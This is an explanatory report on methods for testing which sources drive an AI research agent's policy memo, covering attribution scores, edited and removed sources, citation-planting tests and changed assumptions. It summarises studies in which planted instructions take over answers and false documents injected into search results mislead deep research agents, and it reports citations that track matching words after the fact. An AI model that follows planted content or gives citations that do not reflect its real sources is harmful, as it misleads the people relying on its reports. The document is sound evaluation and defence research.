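A deep research agent may read hundreds of documents, and a tester may want to know which paragraph in them mattered. Two methods from 2024 reduce the cost by not writing anything new. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, so software can calculate how likely the model would have been to write its original response if a source had been missing. The leave-one-out score of source *i* is then:

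**Score of source *i* = log p(response | question, all sources) − log p(response | question, all sources except *i*)**

A high score means that the original response becomes much less likely without the source. Calculating every score takes one pass through the model for each source, plus one for the full set. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, approximate these scores with three shortcuts:

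- They store the model's calculations for the text before the deleted source and use them again. This saves about half of the computation in theory and made the process about 1.6 times faster in practice.
- They remove whole paragraphs first, then test individual sentences only in the paragraphs that scored highest. A paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
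- They use a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's response. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.94 with an 8-billion-parameter substitute and 0.88 with a 1-billion-parameter one.

Together, the shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. All the tests used question answering with supplied documents. Starting with groups is risky when evidence repeats. If two paragraphs contain the same fact, both may score low and drop out before anyone tests their sentences.

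ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, removes many sources at once. Each source has a 50% chance of staying in. For each random subset, the software calculates the probability *p* of the original response and converts it to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit and is easier to model. It then fits a linear model:

**log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d**

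Here *v* is 1 if a source is present and 0 if it is missing, *w* is that source's score, *b* is a constant, and *d* is the number of sources. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most scores to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sources, which is also why few removals are needed. In one example, 32 random subsets were enough for a text of 98 sentences. This takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the response, but the same subsets can then be used to examine any statement in it.

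There is some evidence that ContextCite finds sources that influenced a model's answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied it to documents with planted instructions meant to take over the answer. The attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B, a small open model, in 91 cases, and ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in 90 of them. But a planted command has an unusually strong effect, and the influence of ordinary evidence in a policy memo would be harder to detect.

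Both methods need the probability of a response that has already been written, with and without each source. Abbas and colleagues note that closed frontier models do not provide these probabilities. Someone testing such a model could adapt ContextCite by giving it random subsets of the sources, having it write a memo from each, and fitting a second model to predict from the included sources whether the memo recommends option A. With eight sources, 200 runs would include about 50 in which S2 and S5 are both missing. This takes little more computation than removing the sources one by one and would reveal the redundancy between S2 and S5, but the estimate of each source's effect may be noisier.

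When a source is removed, the probability of a memo's exact wording can fall sharply even if the model would still recommend option A in different words. Scoring only the line that names the option avoids this, but the rest of the memo stays in place and still reflects the missing source. For a strategic document, it is therefore safer to use these methods to choose which sources to test, and to confirm the choices with full reruns.

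Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation further or to handle sources that interact. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are provably enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once, assuming a certain kind of stability in the model's behavior. *SPEX* (2025) looks for combinations of inputs. In its example, a review says an actor's work "never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately treat "never" and "fails" as individually positive, while SPEX identifies the pair. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) needs a tenth as many model calls as SPEX and reproduces the model's outputs 20% more accurately than methods that score each input separately.

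*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores to tell whether a model's content came from its documents or its prior knowledge. The method adds up the positive scores and counts a source as used if its share of the total is at least average. With the memo's figures for S2 and S5, S2 would have the whole total, so the rule would attribute S5's content to the model's prior knowledge, when S5 actually scores zero because S2 contains the same data.

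### When a linear model misleads

A linear model assumes that each source adds the same amount whatever else is present. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this to fail when many sources contain the same information, and the memo shows how. The best linear fit to the four shares for S2 and S5 starts at 0.4625 and adds 0.275 for S2 and 0.225 for S5. (ContextCite would fit transformed probabilities instead of shares, but the problem is the same.)

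| Sources present | Actual share | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| S2 and S5 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| S2 only | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| S5 only | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Neither | 0.35 | 0.46 |

The fit shows that both sources matter, which leave-one-out did not detect. With two sources, the fit's scores equal the Shapley values. The fit also gives the correct effect of removing both sources, 0.50. But it predicts that removing S2 alone would lower the share by 0.275, when the actual drop is 0.05.

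Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a few random subsets out of the fit and checking how well the linear model predicts them. One measure they propose is rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions with that of the results. It is about 0.95 for the memo, so the model would pass easily despite its errors. Comparing the predicted and actual values directly is a better check.

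The scores can also be unstable. *One Fact, Many Places* ran ContextCite on 69 questions about long documents, 25 of them with the relevant fact repeated. The scores from 64 random subsets had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with the scores from 128. A tester who relies on the ranking should run the method twice with different subsets and check whether the same sources rank highest.

### What removal leaves open

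Abbas and colleagues tested whether removing passages could distinguish answers based on the passages from answers based on the model's memory. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, removing one passage at a time (leave-one-out) scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on six models. ContextCite, which they ran on one model, scored 0.51. Removing all the passages did somewhat better, scoring between 0.62 and 0.75. Abbas and colleagues suggest that deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer at once, so the test never forces a choice between the model's memory and the passage.

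Removing S7 leaves the model with no survey to consider, so it also doesn't show how the recommendation would change if the survey had found that most experts opposed audits now. The model might recommend option A in 17 of 20 runs without S7 and in only 5 of 20 if S7 reported the opposite result. Or it might recommend option A in 17 of 20 runs either way, which would mean that it was ignoring contrary evidence. An official who thinks the experts may change their minds needs to know which would happen, but removing S7 gives 17 of 20 in both cases.

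## Altering or contradicting a source

Altering S7 to report the opposite result shows how the recommendation would differ if the experts changed their minds. Altering a source takes more care than removing it, because someone has to write the new text and a clumsy edit can itself affect the recommendation.

### Kinds of edit

Suppose S7 contains the sentence "Of the 400 experts surveyed, 62% favored requiring outside audits now." Five kinds of edit cover most purposes:

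| Kind of edit | Edited material | Prediction for the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Among 400 experts who took part, 62% supported making outside audits compulsory now." | No change |
| Changed value | 62% becomes 51% | Small shift to option B at most |
| Reversed finding | "62% opposed requiring outside audits now." | Some shift to option B |
| Narrowed scope | "62% favored requiring outside audits of military systems now." | Small shift to option B at most |
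| Added contrary document | S7 stays as it is, and a new source reports a survey with the opposite result | Small shift to option B, with the disagreement mentioned |

The paraphrase is the matched control for edits that rewrite S7, because it changes the wording but not the evidence. For an added document, the control is a document of similar length that favors neither option. As with removal, the net effect is the share of runs recommending option A with the control minus the share with the altered version.

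Suppose the tester gets these results from 20 runs of each version:

| Version of S7 | Runs recommending option A |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 18 of 20 |
| Paraphrased | 18 of 20 |
| Removed | 17 of 20 |
| Reversed | 5 of 20 |

Removing the survey makes almost no difference to the recommendation, but reversing its finding has a net effect of 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. An official could therefore probably ignore the news that the publisher had withdrawn S7, but should reopen the decision if a new edition of the survey found most experts opposed.

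### Conditions for a valid edit

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, set three conditions for editing a source. The edit must change the claim, not just reword it. It must keep the same type of information and sentence structure, so that a quantity replaces a quantity. The edited text must be grammatical and plausible in context. In their example, "Nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well" becomes "Nearly two thirds of primary schools performed well."

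That edit meets all three conditions, but it would change few decisions. A test of a recommendation therefore also requires a change large enough to matter to a careful reader. If the tester lowers S7's figure from 62% to 58% and the system still recommends option A, the system has done nothing wrong.

The edited material also has to be consistent. If the tester reverses S7's main finding but leaves a table showing 62% in favor, the test measures how the model handles a source that contradicts itself. Leaving the old result in the agent's notes causes a similar problem. If the source is well known, the model may have learned the real finding in training and may discount the edited one. Using an obscure source, or one published after the model was trained, reduces this risk.

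Karkehabadi and colleagues developed their method to detect facts missing from summaries. They used 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which only one summary included a particular fact. They changed that fact in the source and measured how much the change lowered the probability a model assigned to each summary, expecting a larger drop for the summary that included the fact. The size of the drop distinguished the two kinds of summary with scores of 0.71 to 0.78 on four open models, where 0.5 is guessing. When they shuffled the edits so that the changes no longer matched the facts being tested, the scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.55.

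When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the average effect of rewording, the scores dropped to between 0.59 and 0.62, so much of the apparent response to the changed fact was a response to the changed wording. The probability of a fixed text is more sensitive to wording than a choice between two options, so a test of the memo should be less affected. Still, checking this with 20 paraphrased runs would take little work.

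Replacing a fact did not clearly beat deleting it, which scored between 0.73 and 0.79. The reason to alter S7 rather than delete it is that an altered S7 can point toward option B. Averaging over up to three replacements for each fact raised the scores by about 0.05, and on one model, using two replacements instead of one roughly halved the variation due to the choice of replacement. A tester could likewise write two or three versions of the reversed survey and divide the runs among them.

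### How often answers follow an edited passage

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, measured how a small search agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, responds to each kind of edit. They had trained the agent by counterfactual replay, which estimates the value of an action by returning to a saved point in a run, taking a different action, and comparing the final scores. The training did not involve the edits. For each kind of edit, they prepared 300 pairs of original and edited passages, decided on the right response in advance, and tested eight separately trained copies of the agent.

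| Edit | Right response | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Same answer | 92.21% |
| Irrelevant text added | Same answer | 93.83% |
| Evidence deleted | An answer that other passages support, or a statement that the evidence is insufficient | 74.83% |
| Value changed | Answer and citation match the new value | 71.00% |
| Relation changed | Answer and citation match the new relation | 69.38% |
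| Scope changed | Answer and citation match the new scope | 62.25% |

Success averaged 69.36% on the four kinds of edit that change the meaning, or 67.54% excluding deletions. An agent trained by a different method on the same kind of replay records averaged 63.78% on all four.

In one case, the edit changed "founded" to "funded", so that Nila Voss had only paid for an observatory and Tomas Reed had founded it. The agent named Reed and cited the right passage, while the comparison agent still named Voss. In another case, the question was how many clinics had opened by the end of 2019, and the edit moved two openings from December 2019 to January 2020. The correct answer fell from five to three, but the same two passages were the right citations before and after. The comparison agent still answered five, and checking only which passages it cited would not have revealed the error.

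An agent can fail by keeping its old answer or by switching to a wrong one, so these percentages do not measure the share of answers that the edits influenced. When "None of the six sensors passed calibration" became "Not all of the six sensors passed calibration", the agent changed its answer to say that some sensors had passed. The edited sentence does not establish that, since it is also true if every sensor failed. The edit clearly influenced the answer, but Meng and colleagues rightly counted the answer as a failure.

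The low score on scope is a concern for policy work, where a lot can depend on whether a finding covers all developers or only some. But the questions were short and had definite answers. These success rates may not carry over to a memo with eight sources, where the edited passage is a much smaller part of the material.

### The planting test

A different kind of edit tests whether a citation follows its source. The tester leaves the cited passage alone and changes one that should not matter:

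1. The model answers a question from several passages and cites them.
2. The tester copies a few words from a sentence in the answer and pastes them into a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers again with the same instructions, and the tester checks whether the sentence now cites the altered passage.

In a case from Khan and Bhuyan, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode, even though the article about Ledger was still there.

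Wallat and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model designed to answer from documents. They used questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. When they planted a short phrase in a random passage, the model cited that passage for the phrase in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. They concluded that post-rationalization is probably common.

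Those results have no control, meaning runs on the same passages without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan added one and repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They planted four words at a time and subtracted the rate at which the model cited the same passage without them:

| Question set | Relevant but uncited passage | Passage from another question |
|---|---|---|
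| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% |

For relevant but uncited passages, the researchers could work out the control rate without new runs. Removing the planted words restores the original input exactly, and they had turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words. The model therefore had to repeat its original answer, in which the sentence did not cite that passage, so the control rate is zero by design. Passages from another question needed new runs. Across all models tested, the sentence cited the passage without the planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

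The control mattered most for passages that the model was already citing for another sentence, since their raw rates were high because of how they were selected, not because of the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan then counted only cases where the sentence that supplied the words switched its citation. On that stricter count, planting raised the rate by 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

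Both studies used Natural Questions and planted words in relevant but uncited passages, but one found 57% and the other 14.0%. These figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different models and allowed different numbers of citations. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so a model had to drop the original citation to cite the altered passage. Command R+ can attach several citations to one phrase, so it could cite the altered passage and keep the original citation.

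The studies also divided by different totals. Wallat and colleagues counted only runs in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. Dividing the 116 citations of random passages by all 1,344 cases would give about 9% instead of 12%. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, because they found that the chosen words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when they had planted nothing. The gap between 57% and 14.0% therefore does not show that Command R+ cites less faithfully than Qwen.

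The rates also vary with the documents. The rate was only 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses web pages and longer answers. The other three sets use Wikipedia, and Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which difference mattered. Anyone who wants a rate for policy memos will have to measure it separately.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None cited significantly more faithfully than the original model. Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from it by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search was slightly worse on all four question sets, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was significant. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so it could have missed a small improvement. All the models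 received the same five passages and could not search, so the result may not hold when agents choose their own documents.

A citation may also move because the model was told to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage does contain the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and have not checked by hand how often it applies. Even then, the citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from. The Ledger article supported the whole answer, while the altered plot summary contained only a fragment of a sentence, so a citation that moves from one to the other is tracking matching words.

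For the memo, a tester could paste a few words from the sentence citing S7 into S4, the background source on how audits work. If the citation moves to S4, the official should not use the memo's citations to judge which sources influenced it. S7 may still have influenced the recommendation, and the tester would have to remove or alter it to find out.

### False documents in whole reports

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, added false documents to the material that deep research agents search, then checked the finished reports. They wrote a specific false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and generated documents supporting it. One was that a chemistry program had a new feature, which does not exist, and that 92% of research groups in the field had adopted it. They tested two open-source agent frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language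 models. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if the report endorsed it, not if it merely mentioned or rejected it.

Without a false document, no report adopted the false conclusion, as one would expect with claims this specific. With one false document, an average of 54.7% of reports adopted it. With two to five, the average rose only slightly, to between 58% and 61%.

When the false documents appeared mattered more than anything else Zhu and colleagues varied. The adoption rate was 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search results, 44.2% when they could appear in later searches, and 85.5% when they appeared at the end of the last search results, just before the agent wrote the report. Zhu and colleagues suggest that early exposure leaves time for further research to challenge or displace the false claim. If so, a contrary document added just before the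 writing step may have a much larger effect than the same document would have in a full run.

The apparent source mattered too. Documents attributed to prestigious institutions had an adoption rate of 61.0%, compared with 57.7% for mid-level institutions and 46.2% for sources with little authority. Style had a larger effect, with 61.0% for documents written like academic papers and 37.5% for social media posts. Position in the search results hardly mattered, with rates of 66.2% at the top of the list and 64.5% at the bottom. (The comparisons of stage, authority and position allowed up to three false documents per run, so their rates are not directly comparable with the 54.7% for a single document.)

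They also tested Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, supplying the documents as local files. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. It was much more sensitive to authority than the open-source agents, and adopted the conclusion only 8% of the time when the sources had little authority.

Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with access to search all judged it misleading, and those five included all three models that ran the open-source agents. A model that recognizes a false document when asked to check it apparently does not always reject it in the middle of a long research task. Instructing DeerFlow to verify important claims lowered the rates from 60–76% to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report instead lowered them to 20–58%. Using both worked best for two of the models, but for the third it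 was worse than either one alone.

A tester who adds a document should record whether the agent ever retrieved it. Zhu and colleagues split the adoption rate in two:

**Adoption rate = (share of runs that retrieve a false document) × (share of those runs that adopt its conclusion)**

With the Intern-S1-Pro model, WebThinker retrieved a false document in 72% of runs and adopted its conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55% of all runs. DeerFlow retrieved one in 94% of runs and adopted its conclusion in 80.9% of those, or 76% of all runs. Most of WebThinker's apparent resistance came from not finding the false documents. Similarly, an unchanged memo might mean only that the agent never saw the contrary survey.

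In Zhu and colleagues' study, an agent might not have found any document that refuted the false claim. *DRNOISE* (2026) is a stricter test because refuting evidence is always available. Each of its 100 tasks has two sets of records that lead to the same correct answer, although no single record states it. In one task, the agent has to combine certificate and delivery records to find which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. The altered version keeps every record and adds one ordinary-looking document that names the wrong supplier.

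That one document reduced accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points in the four models that did well without it. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 88.7% to 1.0%. These four models switched to the planted answer on 72.6% to 98.1% of the tasks they had answered correctly without the document.

The false document also seems to have cut the research short. GPT-5.4 made an average of 7.1 searches per task without the document and 4.5 with it. The number of tasks in which it found a complete set of records fell from 45 to 16, although it always found at least one true record. Missing evidence was not the only problem, because in two runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after the search had returned records that refuted it.

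The source's apparent credibility mattered less than one might hope. Among tasks it had previously solved, GPT-5.4 switched to the planted answer 84.0% of the time when the false document was a trade publication's review, 82.7% when it was an official audit report, and 54.3% when it was a hedged post on an anonymous forum. A general instruction to verify evidence raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28 out of 100. Instructions that specifically warned about the difference between summaries and records raised it to 64 or 67, but to write them, a user would have to know what kind of error to expect.

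GPT-5.4 did far better when it received all the records directly instead of having to search, answering 91 of the 100 tasks correctly with the false document present. This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that agents are most vulnerable just before they write. A likely explanation is that GPT-5.4 had everything it needed to reject the false document, while an agent that receives one after its last search can't look for contrary evidence. The models and tasks also differed. For the memo, the result of a writing-only test will depend on whether the frozen sources contain enough evidence to refute the document the tester adds.

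These experiments put the false documents in search results or local files that only the agents under test could see. Testers should do the same, because an invented survey published on the open web could mislead readers and other AI systems.

### Influence and good judgment

Meng and colleagues count it as a success when an agent names the new founder after a passage about an observatory is changed, while *DRNOISE* counts it as a failure when an agent adopts the answer in a planted document. Both results show that the altered material influenced the agent, but whether the agent was right to follow it depends on the rest of the evidence. The edited observatory passages no longer supported the old answer, whereas in *DRNOISE* all the records supporting the old answer were still available.

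The prediction for an edit must therefore consider all the material after the edit, not just the source that changed. Reversing the survey's result (S7) had a net effect of 0.65, which shows that the result can influence the recommendation. But the memo presents the survey as a minor reason, and the incident data in S2 and S5 have not changed. A careful analyst might become less confident in option A without abandoning it in most runs. So the system either gives expert opinion more weight than the memo indicates or is too easily swayed by any contrary source.

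To tell these apart, the tester can add contrary evidence of different strengths:

| Edit | What a careful analyst would do | If the recommendation changes | If it does not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct S2 and S5 to show that incidents are very rare | Probably switch to option B | The incident data had influence, and the change is reasonable | The system may be ignoring its main stated reason |
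| Add an anonymous post claiming that audits never work | Keep option A | The post had influence, and the system is too easily swayed | The system may have rejected the post or never used it |

A system with good judgment should respond to the corrected data and not to the post. A system that switches to option B in both cases responds to its sources but does not weigh them well, a flaw that the first edit alone would not reveal.

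A tester who relies on a general quality score can miss this problem. Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Sell Me This Stock*, replayed 23-turn financial advice conversations with eight language models, once with accurate market data and once with manipulated data. With the manipulated data, the models recommended products that did not suit the client's stated risk tolerance, but standard quality scores stayed almost the same. One such score, NDCG, measures the general relevance of the recommended items, so a risky stock can score as well as a safe one. Wu and colleagues call this "evaluation blindness". A memo that switched to option B because of an anonymous post could be just as clear, relevant and well cited as the original, so a tester who scored only those qualities would not notice the change in advice.

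## Changing a stated assumption

A tester can change a source by editing a document that the model reads, but many assumptions don't appear in any such document. In the audit memo, for example, the model may have supplied A1, the assumption that the government can staff the auditors within six months, without taking it from any of the eight sources. Deleting A1 from the finished memo would not test its effect, because the memo is output and the model may assume the same thing on the next run. The tester has to add a different assumption to the input.

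### Why assumptions are harder to change

An assumption often appears in several places. For example, the agent's notes may contain the line "auditors in post by June", the outline may schedule the first audits for the autumn, and a source may mention in passing that audit firms are ready to start. If the tester changes only one of these, the model receives two versions of the assumption and can use either.

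Changing one assumption can also make another false. Suppose A2 is that the first audit reports will arrive within a year. If staffing takes two years, A2 is false, and a model given the new A1 and the old A2 has to reason from conflicting premises. A5, that developers will give outsiders enough access, can stay because it doesn't depend on staffing.

Finally, an assumption can be false in many ways. A1 is false whether staffing takes seven months or ten years, but a delay of one month should hardly affect the advice.

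### The procedure, applied to A1

1. Write the assumption as one sentence with a definite value, such as "Staffing the auditors will take six months." Choose a new value that is different enough to matter, such as two years.
2. State the new version as a given, among the facts of the case and ahead of the sources.
3. Search the sources, notes and outline for anything that directly contradicts the new version, and correct it. Remove any other assumption that can no longer hold, such as A2.
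4. Prepare a matched control that states the original version, six months, in the same words and the same place.
5. Run the writing step 20 times on each version, from the beginning and without the old memo.
6. Check whether each new memo accepted the change, before looking at what it recommends.
7. Count the runs that recommend option A and calculate the net effect, as for a removed source.

In step 3, the tester should repair only direct contradictions. If the tester also adds that audits would come too late to help, the tester has done the reasoning that the model is being tested on. If the tester removes A2 instead of rewriting it, the model has to work out when the first reports would arrive.

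The control is necessary because putting any statement about staffing at the top of the input draws attention to staffing. That alone might make the model more cautious, even if the figure is still six months.

The old memo must be removed because a model may stick to its earlier advice if that advice is still in its context. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) takes the same precaution when testing whether a changed case reverses a model's prediction.

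The tester should word the changed assumption in more than one way, as with the reversed survey, because wording alone can affect the recommendation. For example, "After six months, a quarter of the auditors will be in post" and "After six months, three quarters of the posts will be empty" describe the same situation. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on pairs of equivalent descriptions like these, one in terms of gains and the other in terms of losses. Depending on the model, the category of recommendation changed in 22% to 63% of cases, more often than when the wording stayed the same.

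### Checking that the new memo accepted the change

A model can be given a changed assumption and still answer as if it had not changed. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gave models a premise and asked whether one event causes another. When the premise agreed with the models' existing knowledge, they were right at least 90% of the time. When it added new information, accuracy was between 60% and 75% without extra training. When it contradicted that knowledge, accuracy fell to about 50% for both GPT-4o and GPT-5, no better than guessing.

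The questions themselves may have caused some of those errors. One asked the model to assume that heavy rain makes deserts expand, then say whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. A person could accept that premise and still hesitate to answer. A two-year staffing delay is much easier to believe than rain that creates deserts, so tests on a memo should produce fewer failures of this kind. Testers should still look for two failures that Yamin and colleagues describe. A model may ignore the premise and use what it learned in training, or it may follow the prompt even where the premise is irrelevant.

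The simplest check is to hide the recommendation and read what the memo assumes about staffing. The tester can also ask the model about the facts separately. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) illustrates this with a community group that can either keep a promise to run a workshop for four people or run a different workshop for seven. The model receives three questions in separate calls: which option the group should choose, which keeps the promise, and which serves more people. If an intervention has changed only the model's priorities, the first answer may change but the other two should not.

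For the memo, asking how long staffing will take shows whether the model registered the new figure, and asking when audits would begin under option A shows whether it worked out what follows from it.

Suppose 18 of the 20 control runs recommend option A, and the 20 edited runs come out like this:

| Edited memo | Recommends option A | Recommends option B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts that staffing takes two years | 2 | 14 |
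| Still relies on six months | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 14 |

Counting every run, the effect is again 0.60. Dropping the four memos that ignored the change would raise it to 0.90 − 0.125 = 0.775, but could bias the result. Those may be the runs in which the model was most likely to recommend option A, and the tester has not dropped any similar runs from the control. It is safer to keep all the runs and calculate a range. If the model had accepted the change in those four runs, it would still have recommended option A in anywhere from none to all of them, so the effect would have been between 0.60 and 0.80. If many more memos fail the check, the tester should look for a contradiction missed in step 3, repair it and start again.

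### Strategic advice that barely responds to context

The best-known study of whether AI advice responds to the client's situation is by Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, an article in *Harvard Business Review*. They gave seven leading models seven choices that companies often face:

- Explore new opportunities or exploit existing ones
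- Centralize or decentralize
- Plan for the short term or the long term
- Compete or collaborate
- Make radical or incremental changes
- Differentiate the product or compete on cost
- Automate jobs or use technology to assist workers

On most of these, the models favored the same side regardless of the company, recommending differentiation over low cost, assisting workers over automation, and the long term over the short term. In one clear exception, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study, ChatGPT tended to favor exploration, while other models leaned toward exploiting what a company already had. When the models did not have to pick a side, they often recommended both, which makes such answers harder to score.

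Romasanta and colleagues then tried to shift these preferences. They ran more than 15,000 trials with different prompts and more than 15,000 with different descriptions of the company, such as a start-up or a conglomerate. The company descriptions changed the share of biased answers by 11% on average. Reversing the order of the two options cut it by 19%.

They call the result "trendslop" and attribute it to training text in which words like "differentiation" and "collaboration" have positive associations. That is plausible, though one cannot tell from the choices alone where a preference came from.

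The order of the options changed the answers more than the description of the company did, even though order has no bearing on which option is better. If a tester editing A1 also happens to list option B first, the measured effect will reflect both changes.

Keeping the order fixed does not fully solve the problem. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) finds that shuffling the options changes a model's answer more often when the model is less certain. Contradicting A1 may leave the model less certain than before, so the order could matter more in the edited runs than in the control runs, and subtracting one from the other would not cancel it. Suppose the tester uses each order for half the runs:

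| Order of options | Control runs recommending A | Edited runs recommending A | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed first | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.50 |
| B listed first | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.70 |
| Both orders | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.60 |

A tester who only listed option A first would have reported 0.50.

The size of the order effect varies a lot between studies. Columbia Business School describes work by Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia in which models consistently favored the first option. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a 2026 test of how models change their answers, found that an option gained only about 2 percentage points from being first. In 82.7% of the combinations of model and question, the answer was the same in all 33 attempts, 12 of which reversed the order. Order may therefore do no harm in a particular system, but splitting the runs between the two orders requires no extra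 runs.

Romasanta and colleagues varied the company but not the reasons the models gave, so their study does not show whether the advice depended on the models' stated assumptions. The 11% figure is also hard to interpret without a prediction for each company. Knowing that a firm is a start-up does not settle whether it should compete on cost, so some of the advice may not have needed to change. A researcher could test this dependence directly by asking a model for its recommendation and assumptions, then contradicting the assumptions one at a time.

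### A case where one stated input drives the advice

Advice can change substantially when an input directly relevant to the question changes. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, asked seven recent models what share of a household's financial assets should be in stocks. They used 800 real household profiles and changed only the client's answer to a question about willingness to take financial risks. This moved the recommended share by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model, while repeating an identical prompt moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points. The result changed little across three rewordings of the prompt.

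The results probably differ from those of Romasanta and colleagues because the kinds of input differ. A risk rating is an explicit value with an obvious link to the share of stocks, while a company description has a looser link to strategy. A1 falls between the two. It has a definite value, but the incident data, the survey and the rest of the memo's argument could also influence the recommendation.

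Bakshi and colleagues also described 100 households eleven times each, once for every rating from 0 to 10. The recommended share rose by 5.3 to 7.8 percentage points for each one-point increase in the rating, depending on the model, and levelled off near the top of the scale. A tester can similarly vary A1 by setting the staffing time to 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. If the share of runs recommending option A falls steadily as the delay grows, that is better evidence of dependence than one large drop, because an oddity in one edited version might have caused the single drop.

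How certain an assumption sounds can also affect the recommendation. When Bakshi and colleagues told the models that clients' answers to the risk question were noisy, the recommended share for clients unwilling to take any risk rose from 4% to 22%. If the tester writes that staffing "might" take two years, a small effect could mean only that the model gave the hedged statement less weight.

### The pull of the prior

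A model may keep a recommendation after an assumption changes because of its prior, meaning what it would recommend without the sources. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) provides some evidence on how priors affect models' answers to policy questions. It uses 40 published findings about the effects of policies and other events, each classified as obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. In one counter-intuitive finding, parents collected their children from daycare later once they could be fined for lateness. Four models answered a question about each finding ten times with each of five prompts, giving 8,000 answers.

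Counter-intuitive findings were not harder across the board. On the 26 questions that asked for the direction of an effect, average accuracy was 69% for counter-intuitive cases and 68.2% for obvious ones. The difference appears when the prompts are compared separately. (The last column follows from He's totals.)

| Prompt | Counter-intuitive cases | All other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 70% | 73% |
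| Reason step by step | 84% | 97% |
| "Some analysts argue" that the policy had no effect | 42% | 31% |

Reasoning step by step helped in both groups, but less when the finding ran against intuition. He takes this to mean that reasoning only partly overcomes the model's first impression. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 71.9%, so the models mostly repeated the same mistakes. GPT-5.2 scored 94.5% on these cases, while GPT-4.1 scored 43.2%.

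Some of the errors may come from the form of the questions. Each question was about what would have happened without the policy, so a model that described the policy's actual effect would get the direction backwards. This would explain the low scores on obvious cases, and perhaps part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning. The study is therefore moderate evidence that reasoning does not easily override a model's prior beliefs, and weaker evidence about how large the problem is.

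In the last row of the table, one unsupported sentence about what some analysts think did more damage than any prior. When a tester changes A1, the new text should therefore give only the staffing time. If it also says that experts now doubt the case for early audits, the model may be responding to that hint rather than to the new staffing time.

### Listing the conditions that would flip a recommendation

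A tester can also start from the recommendation and ask what would reverse it. US intelligence standards already encourage analysts to name indicators that would alter their judgments. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for people who decide whether to use advanced AI systems. They worry that AI-written safety documents can look coherent even if nobody responsible for the decision understands them.

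They propose that the decision-maker complete a set of tests, which they developed around an invented company that makes robots for shared workspaces and is considering an AI coding agent. The immediate decision is whether to keep investing in safety controls. In one test, the decision-maker states what evidence would change the recommendation in either direction. A domain expert then judges whether each condition is concrete, measurable and relevant to an important claim.

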